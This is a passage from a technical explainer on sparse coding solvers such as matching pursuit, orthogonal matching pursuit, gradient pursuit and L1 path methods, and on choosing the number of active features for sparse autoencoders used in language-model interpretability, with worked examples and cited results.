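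In the three-atom example, x = (1, 1, 0) has inner products of 1, 1 and 1.2 with d₁, d₂ and d₃, so matching pursuit picks the wrong atom, d₃, first. It gives d₃ a weight of 1.2, which lowers the squared error from 2 to 0.56 and leaves the residual (0.28, 0.28, −0.635). The true atoms, d₁ and d₂, now have inner products of only 0.28 with the residual, because d₃ has explained away most of what they should explain. If the solver breaks the tie by picking d₁, the code after two steps is (0.28, 0, 1.2) and the squared error is 0.48.

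With more steps, matching pursuit slowly corrects the mistake. It cycles through the three atoms, lowering the weight of d₃ and raising the other two weights, and each full cycle removes 28 per cent of the remaining error in the weights. After 20 steps, the squared error finally falls below 0.01, but d₃ still has a weight of 0.17.

The repair depends on negative updates. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) builds matching pursuit into an autoencoder and picks the feature with the largest inner product instead of the largest absolute inner product. This keeps every weight non-negative, but the solver can then only add to a weight. On the example, it reaches (0.28, 0.28, 1.2) after three steps, with a residual of (0, 0, −0.635). Only lowering the weight of d₃ would help, so the squared error stays at 0.40, although an exact non-negative code exists.

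### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit picks atoms by the same rule, but after each choice it recomputes all the weights by least squares. This is the refit from the previous section, applied to the set S of atoms picked so far. Several groups developed the method independently, and the earliest reference Tropp found is a 1989 paper by Chen, Billings and Luo.

After a refit, the residual is orthogonal to every chosen atom, since otherwise changing that atom's weight would reduce the error further. The solver therefore never picks the same atom twice. Adding an atom cannot raise the error, because a least-squares fit could keep the old weights and give the new atom a weight of zero. If the atoms span the space, the residual reaches zero after at most d steps.

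On the example, orthogonal matching pursuit still picks d₃ first. It then picks d₁, and the refit gives d₁ a weight of 0.4375 and d₃ a weight of 0.9375, with a squared error of 0.44. Only d₂ now has a non-zero inner product with the residual, so the solver picks it third. The refit then returns the true code, (1, 1, 0). The solver never removes an atom, so d₃ stays selected, but least squares gives it a weight of zero.

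As with the L1 solver's refit, this works only because the example has no noise.

A one-pass TopK encoder with W = Dᵀ and no bias picks the same two atoms but doesn't subtract one atom's contribution before computing the other's weight. It gives d₃ a weight of 1.2 and d₁ a weight of 1, the weights each would get if it were the only atom used. This counts their overlap twice, so the squared error is 1.0, higher than with d₃ alone. The table shows the squared error as each method uses more atoms (gradient pursuit is described below).

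| Method | One step or atom | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK with W = Dᵀ | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Gradient pursuit | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |

The comparison is hard on TopK, because a trained encoder need not use W = Dᵀ.

### When to stop

*Efficient Implementation of the K-SVD Algorithm using Batch Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad, 2008) describes two stopping rules. The solver can stop after selecting a fixed number of atoms, k, which approximately minimises the error with at most k atoms. Or it can stop when the squared error falls below a threshold ε, which approximately solves the problem of finding the fewest atoms that reach that accuracy.

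A fixed k gives every activation the same number of atoms, however simple or complicated it is. An error threshold lets the number vary, but the user has to decide how much of the activation counts as noise. In the example, the true L0 is 2, but orthogonal matching pursuit finds the wrong support if it stops at k = 2. With an error threshold of 0.1, it takes the third step and finds the right support, while a threshold of 0.5 stops it too early.

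Greedy runs are also nested, so the first 32 steps of a 64-step run are the same as a run with k = 32. One run therefore gives a series of codes that become more accurate as they become less sparse, whereas an L1 solver must be run again for each λ.

### Gradient pursuit

Exact refits need extra storage, which becomes a problem for very large signals. In *Gradient Pursuits*, Blumensath and Davies (2008) worked with signals such as a 2.5-second jazz recording with 110,592 samples, which was too large for exact orthogonal matching pursuit. Their gradient pursuit replaces the refit with a single gradient step on the weights of the chosen atoms.

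The step needs a direction and a length. The direction is g = D_Sᵀr, the inner products of the chosen atoms with the residual, which the solver has already computed in order to pick the next atom. Changing the weights by g changes the reconstruction by c = D_S g. The step length that reduces the error most is

a = rᵀc / ‖c‖²,

and the update is z_S ← z_S + a g, with the residual falling by a c. As in matching pursuit, the error never rises. The residual is only approximately orthogonal to the chosen atoms, so the solver may pick an atom again, which gives the weights another gradient step without enlarging the support.

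In the example, gradient pursuit takes the same first two steps as matching pursuit. In the third step, gradient pursuit both raises the weight of d₂ by 0.595 and lowers the weight of d₃ by 0.357, whereas matching pursuit changes only the weight of d₂.

Blumensath and Davies tested the solvers on 1,000 random dictionaries of 256 atoms in 128 dimensions. When they built each signal from 64 atoms, gradient pursuit was nearly as accurate as orthogonal matching pursuit, and matching pursuit was much less accurate. With 12 atoms per signal, all the methods found the right atoms. Orthogonal matching pursuit needed 12 steps to reach a negligible error, gradient pursuit slightly more, and matching pursuit nearly 100.

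They also tested approximate conjugate gradient pursuit, which combines the current gradient with the previous update direction. It recovered the exact support in 90 per cent of trials with up to 28 active atoms, while matching pursuit did so only with fewer than 20. Both gradient methods recovered the support less well when they were forced to choose a new atom at every step instead of being allowed to choose earlier ones again.

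Gradient pursuit did better than matching pursuit in the experiments, even though its proven bound is weaker. Let ω be a constant such that, for any residual r, the best atom's squared inner product with r is at least ω‖r‖². Each step of matching pursuit then multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ω. For gradient pursuit, the proven factor is 1 − ω/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. With 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, L is at least 7.1, so the guaranteed reduction per step is at most one-seventh as large. The experiments suggest that gradient pursuit's bound is loose.

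Learned atoms may overlap much more than random atoms, which overlap little. Interpretability researchers have applied pursuit solvers to language-model activations. For example, *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) uses matching pursuit.

### When greedy selection finds the right atoms

Tropp gave a condition under which orthogonal matching pursuit is certain to succeed. Suppose x is an exact sum of k linearly independent atoms, and let S be their support. The exact recovery condition requires every atom dⱼ outside S to satisfy

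‖(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀdⱼ‖₁ < 1.

The vector inside the norm contains the weights that best approximate the wrong atom dⱼ as a linear combination of the correct atoms. The condition requires the absolute values of these weights to add up to less than 1.

The proof is short. Call the weights w, and suppose that the solver has picked only correct atoms so far. The residual is then a combination of correct atoms, so the part of dⱼ that those atoms cannot reproduce is orthogonal to it. This gives

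|dⱼᵀr| = |wᵀD_Sᵀr| ≤ ‖w‖₁ · max over i in S of |dᵢᵀr|.

If ‖w‖₁ is below 1, the best correct atom has a larger inner product than dⱼ, so the solver again picks a correct atom. Orthogonal matching pursuit never repeats an atom, so after k steps it has picked all k correct atoms, and the refit gives the exact weights. By the same argument, matching pursuit and gradient pursuit pick only correct atoms, though they may take more than k steps.

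Tropp proved that the same condition is sufficient for noiseless recovery by L1 minimisation, which minimises ‖z‖₁ subject to Dz = x. If another code uses a wrong atom, replacing that atom with its approximation by correct atoms lowers the sum of absolute weights, so that code cannot be the minimiser.

In the example, the best approximation to d₃ is 0.6d₁ + 0.6d₂. The weights add up to 1.2, so the condition fails. This is also why the L1 solver made a mistake in the previous section, where using d₃ took more weight off the true atoms than it added. The exact L1 problem still has the right answer here, because (1, 1, 0) is the only code that reproduces x. The condition is sufficient for L1 recovery, but this example shows that it isn't necessary.

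The condition is close to necessary for orthogonal matching pursuit. Tropp showed that if codes with k atoms are unique and the condition fails for some support, then the solver chooses a wrong atom first for some signals with that support, so it cannot find the k-atom code in k steps.

The solver may still recover other signals with the same support. If x = a d₁ + b d₂ with a ≥ b > 0, then d₃ has an inner product of 0.6(a + b), which exceeds a only when b is more than two-thirds of a. With weights of 3 and 1, for example, the solver picks d₁, then d₂, and never d₃. Two features of similar strength are therefore harder for it than a strong one and a weak one. Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues (2011) proved in *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares* that some dictionaries have supports that orthogonal matching pursuit never recovers, whatever the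 weights.

Checking the condition directly requires knowing the true support, but the condition holds for every support of size k when the coherence μ satisfies 2k < 1 + 1/μ. The first section uses the same inequality to test for uniqueness, so its limit of 14 active atoms for 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions applies here too.

A finer test uses the cumulative coherence μ₁(k), the largest sum of absolute inner products between one atom and k others. The condition holds whenever μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1. This test helps when a few pairs of atoms overlap strongly and most barely overlap. Tropp analyses a dictionary whose atoms form a sequence, with the inner product between two atoms falling by a factor of five for each step separating them. Plain coherence guarantees recovery of only two active atoms in this dictionary, while cumulative coherence guarantees it for any finite number.

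Real activations are unlikely to be exact sums of a few atoms, so a guarantee about approximation is more relevant. If μ₁(k) is at most 1/3, the norm of the error from orthogonal matching pursuit with k atoms is at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest possible with k atoms. For nine atoms, about as many as plain coherence allows in the 768-dimensional case, the factor is 7.4. Tropp suggests reading the result qualitatively.

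None of this establishes whether greedy or L1 solvers do better in practice. Tropp wrote that the empirical evidence favoured L1 recovery, and four years later Blumensath and Davies pointed to cases where orthogonal matching pursuit did better.

### What the steps cost

Most of the computation in a greedy step goes into Dᵀr, which takes as many multiplications as an encoder pass. Selecting k atoms one at a time therefore takes at least as many multiplications as k encoder passes. With 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions and k = 100, that is 3.8 billion multiplications per activation, about half as many as 100 ISTA iterations with full matrix products. A greedy solver's computation grows directly with the number of active atoms, while ISTA's depends on how quickly it converges.

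The refits add little computation because each new atom adds only one row and one column to D_SᵀD_S, so the solver can update a Cholesky factorisation (a triangular matrix that makes the least-squares equations quick to solve) instead of starting again. The refits and other extra work make up less than 1 per cent of the total operations at these sizes, by Rubinstein and colleagues' count. Gradient pursuit therefore saves few operations on a dictionary like this, though it avoids computing and storing the factorisation.

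The steps for one activation must run in order, because each choice depends on the previous residual. *Efficient Batched CPU/GPU Implementation of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Python* (Lubonja, Præsius and Tran, 2024) keeps a graphics processor busy by processing many activations together, with one large matrix product computing the inner products for the whole batch. If the solver stops at an error threshold, activations finish at different steps, so it must either move the unfinished ones into a smaller batch or keep the finished ones in memory until the end.

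Precomputing G = DᵀD, the table of inner products between atoms that can also speed up ISTA, removes most of the repeated work. The solver needs the residual only for its inner products with the atoms, and it can get those from

Dᵀr = Dᵀx − G_S z_S,

where G_S holds the columns of G for the chosen atoms. It computes Dᵀx once, and then each step combines a few columns of the table instead of multiplying by the whole dictionary. Matching pursuit needs even less, because it changes one weight at a time and so subtracts a multiple of one column.

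Applying the formulas of Rubinstein and colleagues to 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, and counting matching pursuit's operations in the same way, gives these totals per activation, measured in encoder passes:

| Solver | k = 32 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 32 | 100 |
| Matching pursuit with G | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 32 | 101 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit with G | 1.2 | 3.2 |

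Computing G takes about 620 billion operations. Orthogonal matching pursuit with k = 100 saves that many operations after encoding about 84 activations, so computing G first adds work on smaller jobs. In an example from Rubinstein and colleagues, with 512 atoms, 8 of them active, in 256 dimensions, computing G first more than tripled the work for 10 signals but cut it by a factor of seven for 100,000.

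Running times may improve less than these counts, because each activation uses different columns of G, which take time to fetch. The gain also depends on how the solver uses G. Lubonja and colleagues' simpler implementation used it only to build D_SᵀD_S and still multiplied every residual by the dictionary, so G saved at most 15 per cent of the running time. Their other implementation uses G to update the inner products. On a graphics processor, it coded 1,207 face images with 30 atoms each in 0.11 seconds, compared with 0.61 seconds for the simpler one. The dictionary in that test had only 1,207 atoms, so G was small.

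Memory limits greedy solvers on wide dictionaries, because G grows with the square of N. With 131,072 atoms, G takes 69 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, while the dictionary itself takes only 1.2 gigabytes in 2,304 dimensions. With 16 million atoms, the size of the autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 activations, G would take about a petabyte. The faster implementation by Lubonja and colleagues also stores k × N numbers for each activation in the batch, or 6.6 gigabytes for 1,000 activations with k = 100 and 16,384 atoms. If G doesn't fit in memory, a greedy solver has to go back to computing one encoder-sized product per step.

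## Setting the penalty to reach a chosen number of active features

In a sparse decomposition, the dictionary size N is the number of atoms available, and L0 is the number used for one activation. N limits how many different features the dictionary can represent across all inputs, while L0 limits how many can appear in one activation. With 16,384 atoms and an L0 of 100, each activation uses about 0.6 per cent of the dictionary.

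According to a reply in the comments on the forum post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, autoencoders in toy models with more atoms than true features learned a "red triangle" atom in addition to "red" and "triangle", learned duplicate atoms, or left the extra atoms dead.

An L1 solver takes λ as its setting, so researchers cannot choose L0 directly, as they can N. L0 depends on λ, the activation and the dictionary.

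### Why λ has no natural unit

If every activation becomes s times larger, the weights that reconstruct it also become s times larger. The squared error then grows by a factor of s², but the L1 penalty grows only by a factor of s, so λ must also be s times larger to give the same code, apart from its scale. λ therefore has the units of the activations, and a value tuned for one layer may be far too small for a later layer with larger activations. Similarly, doubling the length of every atom halves the weights, so λ must double to keep the same features active.

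Even if every atom has length 1, a larger dictionary needs a slightly higher λ to keep noise out of the code. If an activation were pure Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each dimension, its inner product with each atom would also have standard deviation σ. The largest of N such inner products is usually below σ√(2 ln N), which is 4.4σ for 16,384 atoms and 4.9σ for 131,072.

Deng and colleagues set λ as a fraction of the largest weight and found by experiment that about 10 per cent worked best. This is equivalent to 5 per cent here, because the error term has a factor of ½. Since the weights depend on λ, they guessed a value, computed the codes, reset λ and repeated, which usually took only a couple of rounds. In the three-atom example, with an exact solver, λ starts at 0.1, moves to 0.043 and then settles at 0.047.

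This rule adapts to the scale of the activations, but it doesn't fix the number of active features, and L0 in the example is still 3. It also took too much computation for their experiments on the layers of four BERT models, so they chose a separate λ for each model, low enough for the reconstruction to explain at least 98 per cent of the variance. The values ran from 0.0027 to 0.01, nearly a fourfold range within one family of models.

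### The path of solutions

For any activation there is a λ above which the code is all zeros. At the zero code the residual is x itself, and the optimality conditions allow an atom to stay inactive only if its inner product with the residual is no larger than λ in absolute value. So the code is zero exactly when λ is at least

λ_max = maxᵢ |dᵢᵀx|.

As λ falls below λ_max, the best-matching atom becomes active first, and others follow. In the three-atom example, the inner products are 1, 1 and 1.2, so λ_max is 1.2.

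| λ | Weights of d₁ and d₂ | Weight of d₃ | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From 0.7 up to 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 − λ | 1 |
| Between 0 and 0.7 | 1 − 10λ/7 | 5λ/7 | 3 |

No positive λ gives the true count of 2 active atoms. The two true atoms become active at the same λ because they match the activation equally well, and the wrong atom, d₃, stays active until λ reaches zero.

The tie is specific to this example, but breaking it doesn't solve the problem. If the activation is (1, 0.9, 0), d₁ enters at λ = 0.79 and d₂ at 0.63. Between those values L0 is 2, but the active atoms are d₁ and d₃, so a researcher who tuned λ to the correct count there would get the wrong pair.

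The count can also fall as λ falls. Take the activation (1, 1, −0.05), the original with a little noise added. L0 rises from 0 to 1 and then to 3, as before, but at λ = 0.132 the weight of d₃ reaches zero and L0 drops to 2. The support is then correct until λ = 0.012, when d₃ re-enters with a negative weight.

The sum of the absolute weights, by contrast, never falls as λ falls. Let E₁ and s₁ be half the squared error and the sum of the weights at λ₁, and E₂ and s₂ the same quantities at a larger λ₂. Each code is the best one for its own λ, so

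E₁ + λ₁s₁ ≤ E₂ + λ₁s₂ and E₂ + λ₂s₂ ≤ E₁ + λ₂s₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(s₂ − s₁) ≤ 0, so s₂ cannot exceed s₁. The number of non-zero weights can still rise as λ increases.

### Tracing the path with least-angle regression

Least-angle regression, which Bradley Efron and colleagues published in 2004, can compute the whole path without trying one λ after another. It relies on the shrinkage formula for L1 solvers, in which every weight changes along a straight line as λ falls, as long as the support and the signs stay the same. The solver only has to find the values of λ where the support changes:

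1. Start at λ_max and add the atom with the largest absolute inner product.
2. Lower λ and move the active weights along their lines. Every active atom then has the same absolute inner product, λ, with the residual.
3. Find the next λ at which an inactive atom's inner product also reaches λ in absolute value, or an active weight reaches zero.
4. Add or drop that atom, and return to step 2.

The method is named for step 2, where the reconstruction moves in a direction that makes equal angles with all the active atoms. The basic method only adds atoms. To follow the L1 path exactly, it must also drop an atom when its coefficient reaches zero, as happens at λ = 0.132 for the activation (1, 1, −0.05).

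Orthogonal matching pursuit also adds atoms one at a time, but it fits the chosen atoms completely before picking another, whereas least-angle regression raises their weights only until another atom matches the residual equally well. Both methods need about one product with the whole dictionary each time the set of active atoms changes, so reaching 100 active atoms takes at least as much compute as 100 encoder passes.

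A researcher could stop each path when it reaches k active atoms, which gives every activation the same number of active atoms but a different λ. To find one λ for thousands of activations, it is usually simpler to compute their sparse codes together on a graphics processor at a few trial values of λ.

### A practical search

The following procedure finds a λ for a chosen average L0:

1. Subtract the mean activation, then divide all activations by one constant so that their average length is 1. Scale every atom to length 1.
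2. Set aside a few thousand activations from many different documents. Take the largest |dᵢᵀx| over this batch as the upper limit for λ, since every code is zero there. Take a thousandth of it as the lower limit, and go lower still if the average L0 there is not above the target.
3. Set λ to the geometric mean of the two limits, run the solver to convergence on the whole batch, and measure the average L0.
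4. If the average is above the target, make this λ the new lower limit. Otherwise make it the new upper limit. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the average is close enough.
5. If the dictionary is still changing, repeat the search every so often, starting from a narrow range around the last λ.

Step 3 bisects on log λ because λ can range over several orders of magnitude. Ten rounds narrow a thousandfold range until its ends differ by less than 1 per cent. With 4,096 activations, 100 iterations per activation in each round, and 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the ten rounds require about 3 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, or three seconds on the hardware assumed earlier. Convergence matters more than speed, because an L1 solver that stops early can leave many atoms active that would have dropped to zero with more iterations. The search would then settle on a λ that is too high.

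The search for λ has to be repeated during dictionary learning because the inner products change as the atoms are updated. A λ that gave 50 active atoms at the start may give a different number later.

Autoencoders with an L1 penalty are harder to tune because λ affects L0 only through training, so bisection would require training a new autoencoder for every trial value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) instead adjusted λ during training in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of synthetic activations. After each batch of 1,024 activations, their controller compares a running average of L0 with the target and raises or lowers λ by at most 0.03 per cent. Once L0 is moving towards the target, the adjustments become a hundred times smaller to prevent overshooting. At full speed, the controller takes about 7,700 of the run's roughly 195,000 batches to raise λ tenfold.

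Another approach is to train at several values of λ and interpolate. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, used eight values of λ to compare methods at an L0 of 64. One of their baselines was a gated autoencoder, in which a separate gate decides which atoms are active. At one site in the language model Pythia-1B, its L0 fell to about 14 as λ rose, then climbed back to about 20, in all three training runs. More than one value of λ would therefore give an L0 of 17 there. Plotting L0 against λ before using bisection can reveal this problem.

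### The same average can hide very different counts

A λ shared across activations acts as a fixed threshold, so activations that are larger or contain more features get more active atoms. For example, suppose a batch contains x = (1, 1, 0) and 2x, and λ is 0.8. The first activation has one active atom. The second has all three, as x would at λ = 0.4. The average L0 is 2, which matches the true count, although neither activation has two active atoms.

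Scaling each activation to the same length would remove this difference but would also discard the activation's overall strength. The number of active atoms would still vary with the number of features present. Some of that variation is desirable, since a simple input shouldn't need as many atoms as a complicated one.

### Fixing the count directly

TopK autoencoders do not need a search for the penalty, because k sets the same number of active features for every input. An input can still have fewer than k active features, because the code in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) selects the k largest values and then applies a ReLU, which sets any negative values among them to zero.

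BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the b × k largest values in a batch of b activations, so an activation with many strong features can use more than k atoms while a simpler one uses fewer. The average number of atoms per activation can be a fraction, such as 1.8. During training, an activation's code depends on the other activations in its batch. Researchers remove this dependence after training by replacing the selection with one fixed threshold for all atoms. The average L0 is then close to k only on data similar to the training data.

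A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold τ for each atom. It sets values below τ to zero and leaves larger values unchanged, so it doesn't shrink them as soft-thresholding does. To set its sparsity, Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed in 2024 a loss that penalises the distance from a target L0. Such a penalty can take the form

λ (L0 / L0* − 1)²,

where L0* is the target. The choice of λ matters much less here than it does with an L1 penalty. If one more active atom reduces the reconstruction error by g near the target, setting the derivative to zero shows that L0 settles about g(L0*)²/(2λ) above the target. A large enough λ therefore brings L0 as close as one likes.

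Training with this loss needs an approximation, because the number of active atoms changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. JumpReLU training uses a substitute gradient that is non-zero only in a narrow band around the threshold. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses a smooth version of the count and applies the squared penalty to its average across inputs, so individual inputs can have different counts. It starts from an existing autoencoder and sets the target as a fraction of that autoencoder's L0. The new autoencoders had at most 1 per cent more active atoms than the originals.

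Greedy solvers that stop at an error threshold fix the accuracy instead, so L0 depends on the input.

| Method | Setting | Count for one input | Average count |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 solver | λ | Varies | Needs a search |
| TopK | k | At most k | Close to k |
| BatchTopK | k | Varies | k during training |
| JumpReLU with a target loss | Target L0 | Varies | Close to the target |
| Greedy with an error threshold | Allowed error | Varies | Needs a search |

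All the autoencoder methods in the table set L0 during training. Running a solver with a different setting on the finished dictionary can still change it.

### Estimating the count from the activations

Choosing a target number of active features is harder than setting the penalty to reach it. In 2023, Deng and colleagues tried to estimate the number of active features from the codes. Their solver works like matching pursuit, except that it reduces each weight by a fixed amount and stops when the next weight would not be positive. They then compared four measures of sparsity on the resulting codes.

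Besides overestimating the count, the number of non-zero weights failed to separate sparse data from heavy-tailed data that was not sparse. The final value of the objective depended on the scale of the activations, so it could not be compared between models. Dividing the sum of the weights by the largest weight solved the problem of scale. Their preferred measure, the normalised loss, also charges for whatever the code leaves unexplained:

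(‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁) / (λ × largest weight).

If the reconstruction is perfect, this equals the sum of the weights divided by the largest weight. On the three-atom example, the earlier L1 solution (λ = 0.1 here, or 0.2 in the convention of Deng and colleagues) scores 2.21, while the true count is 2.

They tested the measures on synthetic activations with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions. The normalised loss and the sum divided by the largest weight both tracked the true sparsity up to about 20, then levelled off. However, "true sparsity" in this test was the sum of the active features' strengths. Strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 20 active features counted as 10. A researcher who used the estimate as k would allow only half as many atoms as there were active features.

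The measures are more useful for comparing activations than for choosing k. In the BERT models, the normalised loss was generally lowest for the token embeddings, rose through the middle layers and fell again near the end. This suggests that different layers need different values of k.

### What happens when L0 is wrong

Researchers usually treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off in which fewer active atoms make a code easier to read but less accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that a wrong L0 also changes the features an autoencoder learns.

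Their smallest experiment has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is active 40 per cent of the time, so the true L0 is 2, and the first is positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. They then trained another with an L0 of 1.8, starting from the correct dictionary. The atoms for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first. With negative correlations they gained a negative component, and without correlations the features did not mix. In a language model, this could mean that the atom for French poetry contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely occur together.

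A larger experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. The autoencoder recovered the features when its L0 was 11 and still learned many of them correctly at 18, but at 5 every atom was a mixture of features. At that L0, the mixed dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary, so training to minimise this error moves the autoencoder away from the true features.

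For example, suppose two perpendicular features each have strength 1 when active. Only the first is active on 40 per cent of inputs, both are active on another 40 per cent, and neither is active on the rest. If the code may use only one atom per input, a dictionary with one atom for each feature misses a feature whenever both are active, and its average squared error is 0.4. Tilting the first atom towards the second feature, in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, lowers the error to 0.154. A dictionary with one atom for the first feature and another for the sum of the two would have no error, but it would have no atom for the second feature alone.

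Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for a TopK autoencoder that uses the same directions for encoding and decoding and has no offsets. If some inputs have more than k active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Tilting one of the k selected atoms by a small amount ε towards a feature that the code leaves out reduces the error on those inputs in proportion to ε, while the error it adds on other inputs grows only with ε².

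The proof predicts positive mixing whenever features occur together, even if they are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. It therefore doesn't explain why the experiments found negative mixing, or why they found no mixing when features were uncorrelated. Offsets may account for the difference. A learned offset can supply the average strength of a missing feature, so mixing that feature into an atom helps only to the extent that its strength is correlated with the strength of the atom's own feature.

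These results also undermine the usual plots of reconstruction error against L0, because below the true L0, a method that found the correct features would have higher error than one that mixed them.

### Finding the right L0

Atoms that mix in the same features become more similar. If two atoms contain shares γ₁ and γ₂ of the same extra feature and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine similarity is γ₁γ₂. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose training autoencoders at several values of L0 and comparing the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms. In the 50-feature experiment, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

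The right L0 also depends on the number of atoms, N. For autoencoders with only 25 atoms trained on the same 50 features, similarity was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent. The atoms mixed features less at this L0 than at others, but they still mixed some.

They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 atoms on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama curve had a clear minimum. The curve for layer 5 of Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range, so they looked instead for the elbow, just before the similarity rises sharply at low L0. In both models the elbow was at an L0 of around 200, where scores on more than 100 sparse-probing tasks also peaked.

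Locating an elbow takes judgement, and here probing scores were available to check it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the method is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding an exact optimum, and recommend using it alongside probing where labels exist. They report that most public autoencoders with a listed L0 have one below 100, compared with their estimate of 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

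A single L0 may not suit every atom. At an L0 of 750 on that layer, some atoms seemed to be active too often and others too rarely, based on the inner products between atoms and activations. JumpReLU autoencoders, which have a separate threshold for each atom, did much better on probing than BatchTopK at high L0. In the toy model, the L0 of JumpReLU autoencoders also stayed near the correct value over a wide range of λ.

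If the right L0 is unknown, it is safer to start too high. An autoencoder that began training at an L0 of 20 and moved down to the true value of 11 recovered the correct features, while one that began at 2 and moved up did not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this in an automatic search that starts high and lowers L0 as long as the similarity between atoms keeps falling. The search worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

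### Later evidence

The forum post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* makes the strongest version of the claim, that the only valid L0 is the true one. A later benchmark is a harder test, though not an independent one. It has 16,384 overlapping features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among the features, and a true L0 of 34. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who created the benchmark, trained autoencoders with 4,096 atoms on it at L0 values from 15 to 45.

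No L0 value gave a clean recovery. They scored each atom as a detector for its closest feature using F1, which combines precision (the share of the atom's activity that is correct) with recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that the atom detects). The best autoencoder reached about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for supervised probes. Raising L0 improved recall but reduced precision. For their other experiments they used an L0 of 25, below the true value, which fits the earlier finding that a dictionary with fewer atoms than features needs a lower L0. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so knowing the model's true L0 would not be enough to set a dictionary's L0.

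Evidence from other groups is mixed. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), TopK autoencoders on vision models scored significantly higher for monosemanticity with k = 10 than with larger k. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), however, found that sparser codes often relied more heavily on a few dominant atoms, which were less monosemantic and more likely to duplicate one another. The high scores at k = 10 do not necessarily contradict *Sparse but Wrong*, because an atom that fires only on its strongest examples may look consistent even if its direction mixes several correlated features. Only data with known features can reveal this mixing directly.

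## Running a solver on a dictionary that an autoencoder learned

A trained autoencoder's decoder is a dictionary that any solver can use. A researcher can train an autoencoder as usual, keep the atoms D and the offset c, discard the encoder, and run a solver on x − c. Interpretability researchers call this inference-time optimisation.

An autoencoder's score depends on both its encoder and its dictionary, and running a solver on the learned dictionary separates their effects. Because the dictionary stays the same when the solver replaces the encoder, any change in the score comes from how the codes are computed. Using the same solver on two dictionaries also allows a direct comparison between them, since any difference in score then comes from the dictionaries.

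A solver also lets researchers test a dictionary at a different L0 from the one reached in training. An L1 autoencoder's encoder gives one average L0, so testing at another L0 normally requires training another autoencoder, which learns another dictionary. A greedy solver can use the same dictionary at every L0, and because each run contains all the shorter ones, a single run of 100 steps gives results for every L0 up to 100.

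### Google DeepMind's tests with gradient pursuit

Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) describes an early test on language-model activations. The team used gradient pursuit because it needs only matrix products, so it could run on the same accelerator chips as the language model without moving activations elsewhere and back.

Autoencoder weights are non-negative, so the team changed the solver to pick the atom with the largest inner product, rather than the largest absolute inner product, and to set any negative weight to zero after each gradient step. The solver can still lower the weight of an atom it picked earlier, which the non-negative matching pursuit of Costa and colleagues cannot do.

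The team's pseudocode multiplies by the full dictionary three times per step, so 100 steps take about as many multiplications as 300 encoder passes. On the hardware assumed earlier, coding a million activations with a dictionary of 131,072 atoms in 2,304 dimensions would take 15 minutes, compared with three seconds for the encoder.

The first test used neuron activations from a one-layer model. The team took dictionaries from autoencoders with different L1 penalties, ran the solver at a range of L0 values, put the reconstructions back into the model and measured the loss recovered. At a given L0, the solver generally recovered significantly more of the loss than the encoders did. It performed very poorly with a random dictionary of the same size, so a good solver could not compensate for a bad dictionary. The team saw similar results at other sites and in larger models.

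They were more surprised that the best dictionary came from an autoencoder with an L0 of 99. It beat the dictionaries of sparser autoencoders even when the solver used only a few atoms. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, also found that a solver limited to 10 atoms does better with a dictionary trained at an L0 of about 100 than with one trained at an L0 of 10.

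The pattern also holds without gradient pursuit. Google DeepMind kept the original encoders and set all but the k largest weights they produced to zero. An autoencoder trained with about 100 active atoms and then cut to 20 recovered more of the loss than one trained to use 20.

This fits the later argument in *Sparse but Wrong* that training with too low an L0 makes atoms mix several features. However, an L0 of 99 does not mean that 99 features were present, because L1 autoencoders give many atoms tiny weights that raise L0 but barely affect the reconstruction. Gated autoencoders can remove such weights, and their best dictionary came from training at an L0 of only 20 to 30. When gradient pursuit computed the codes, that dictionary was only marginally better than the best one from an ordinary autoencoder.

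### Choosing atoms and weighting them

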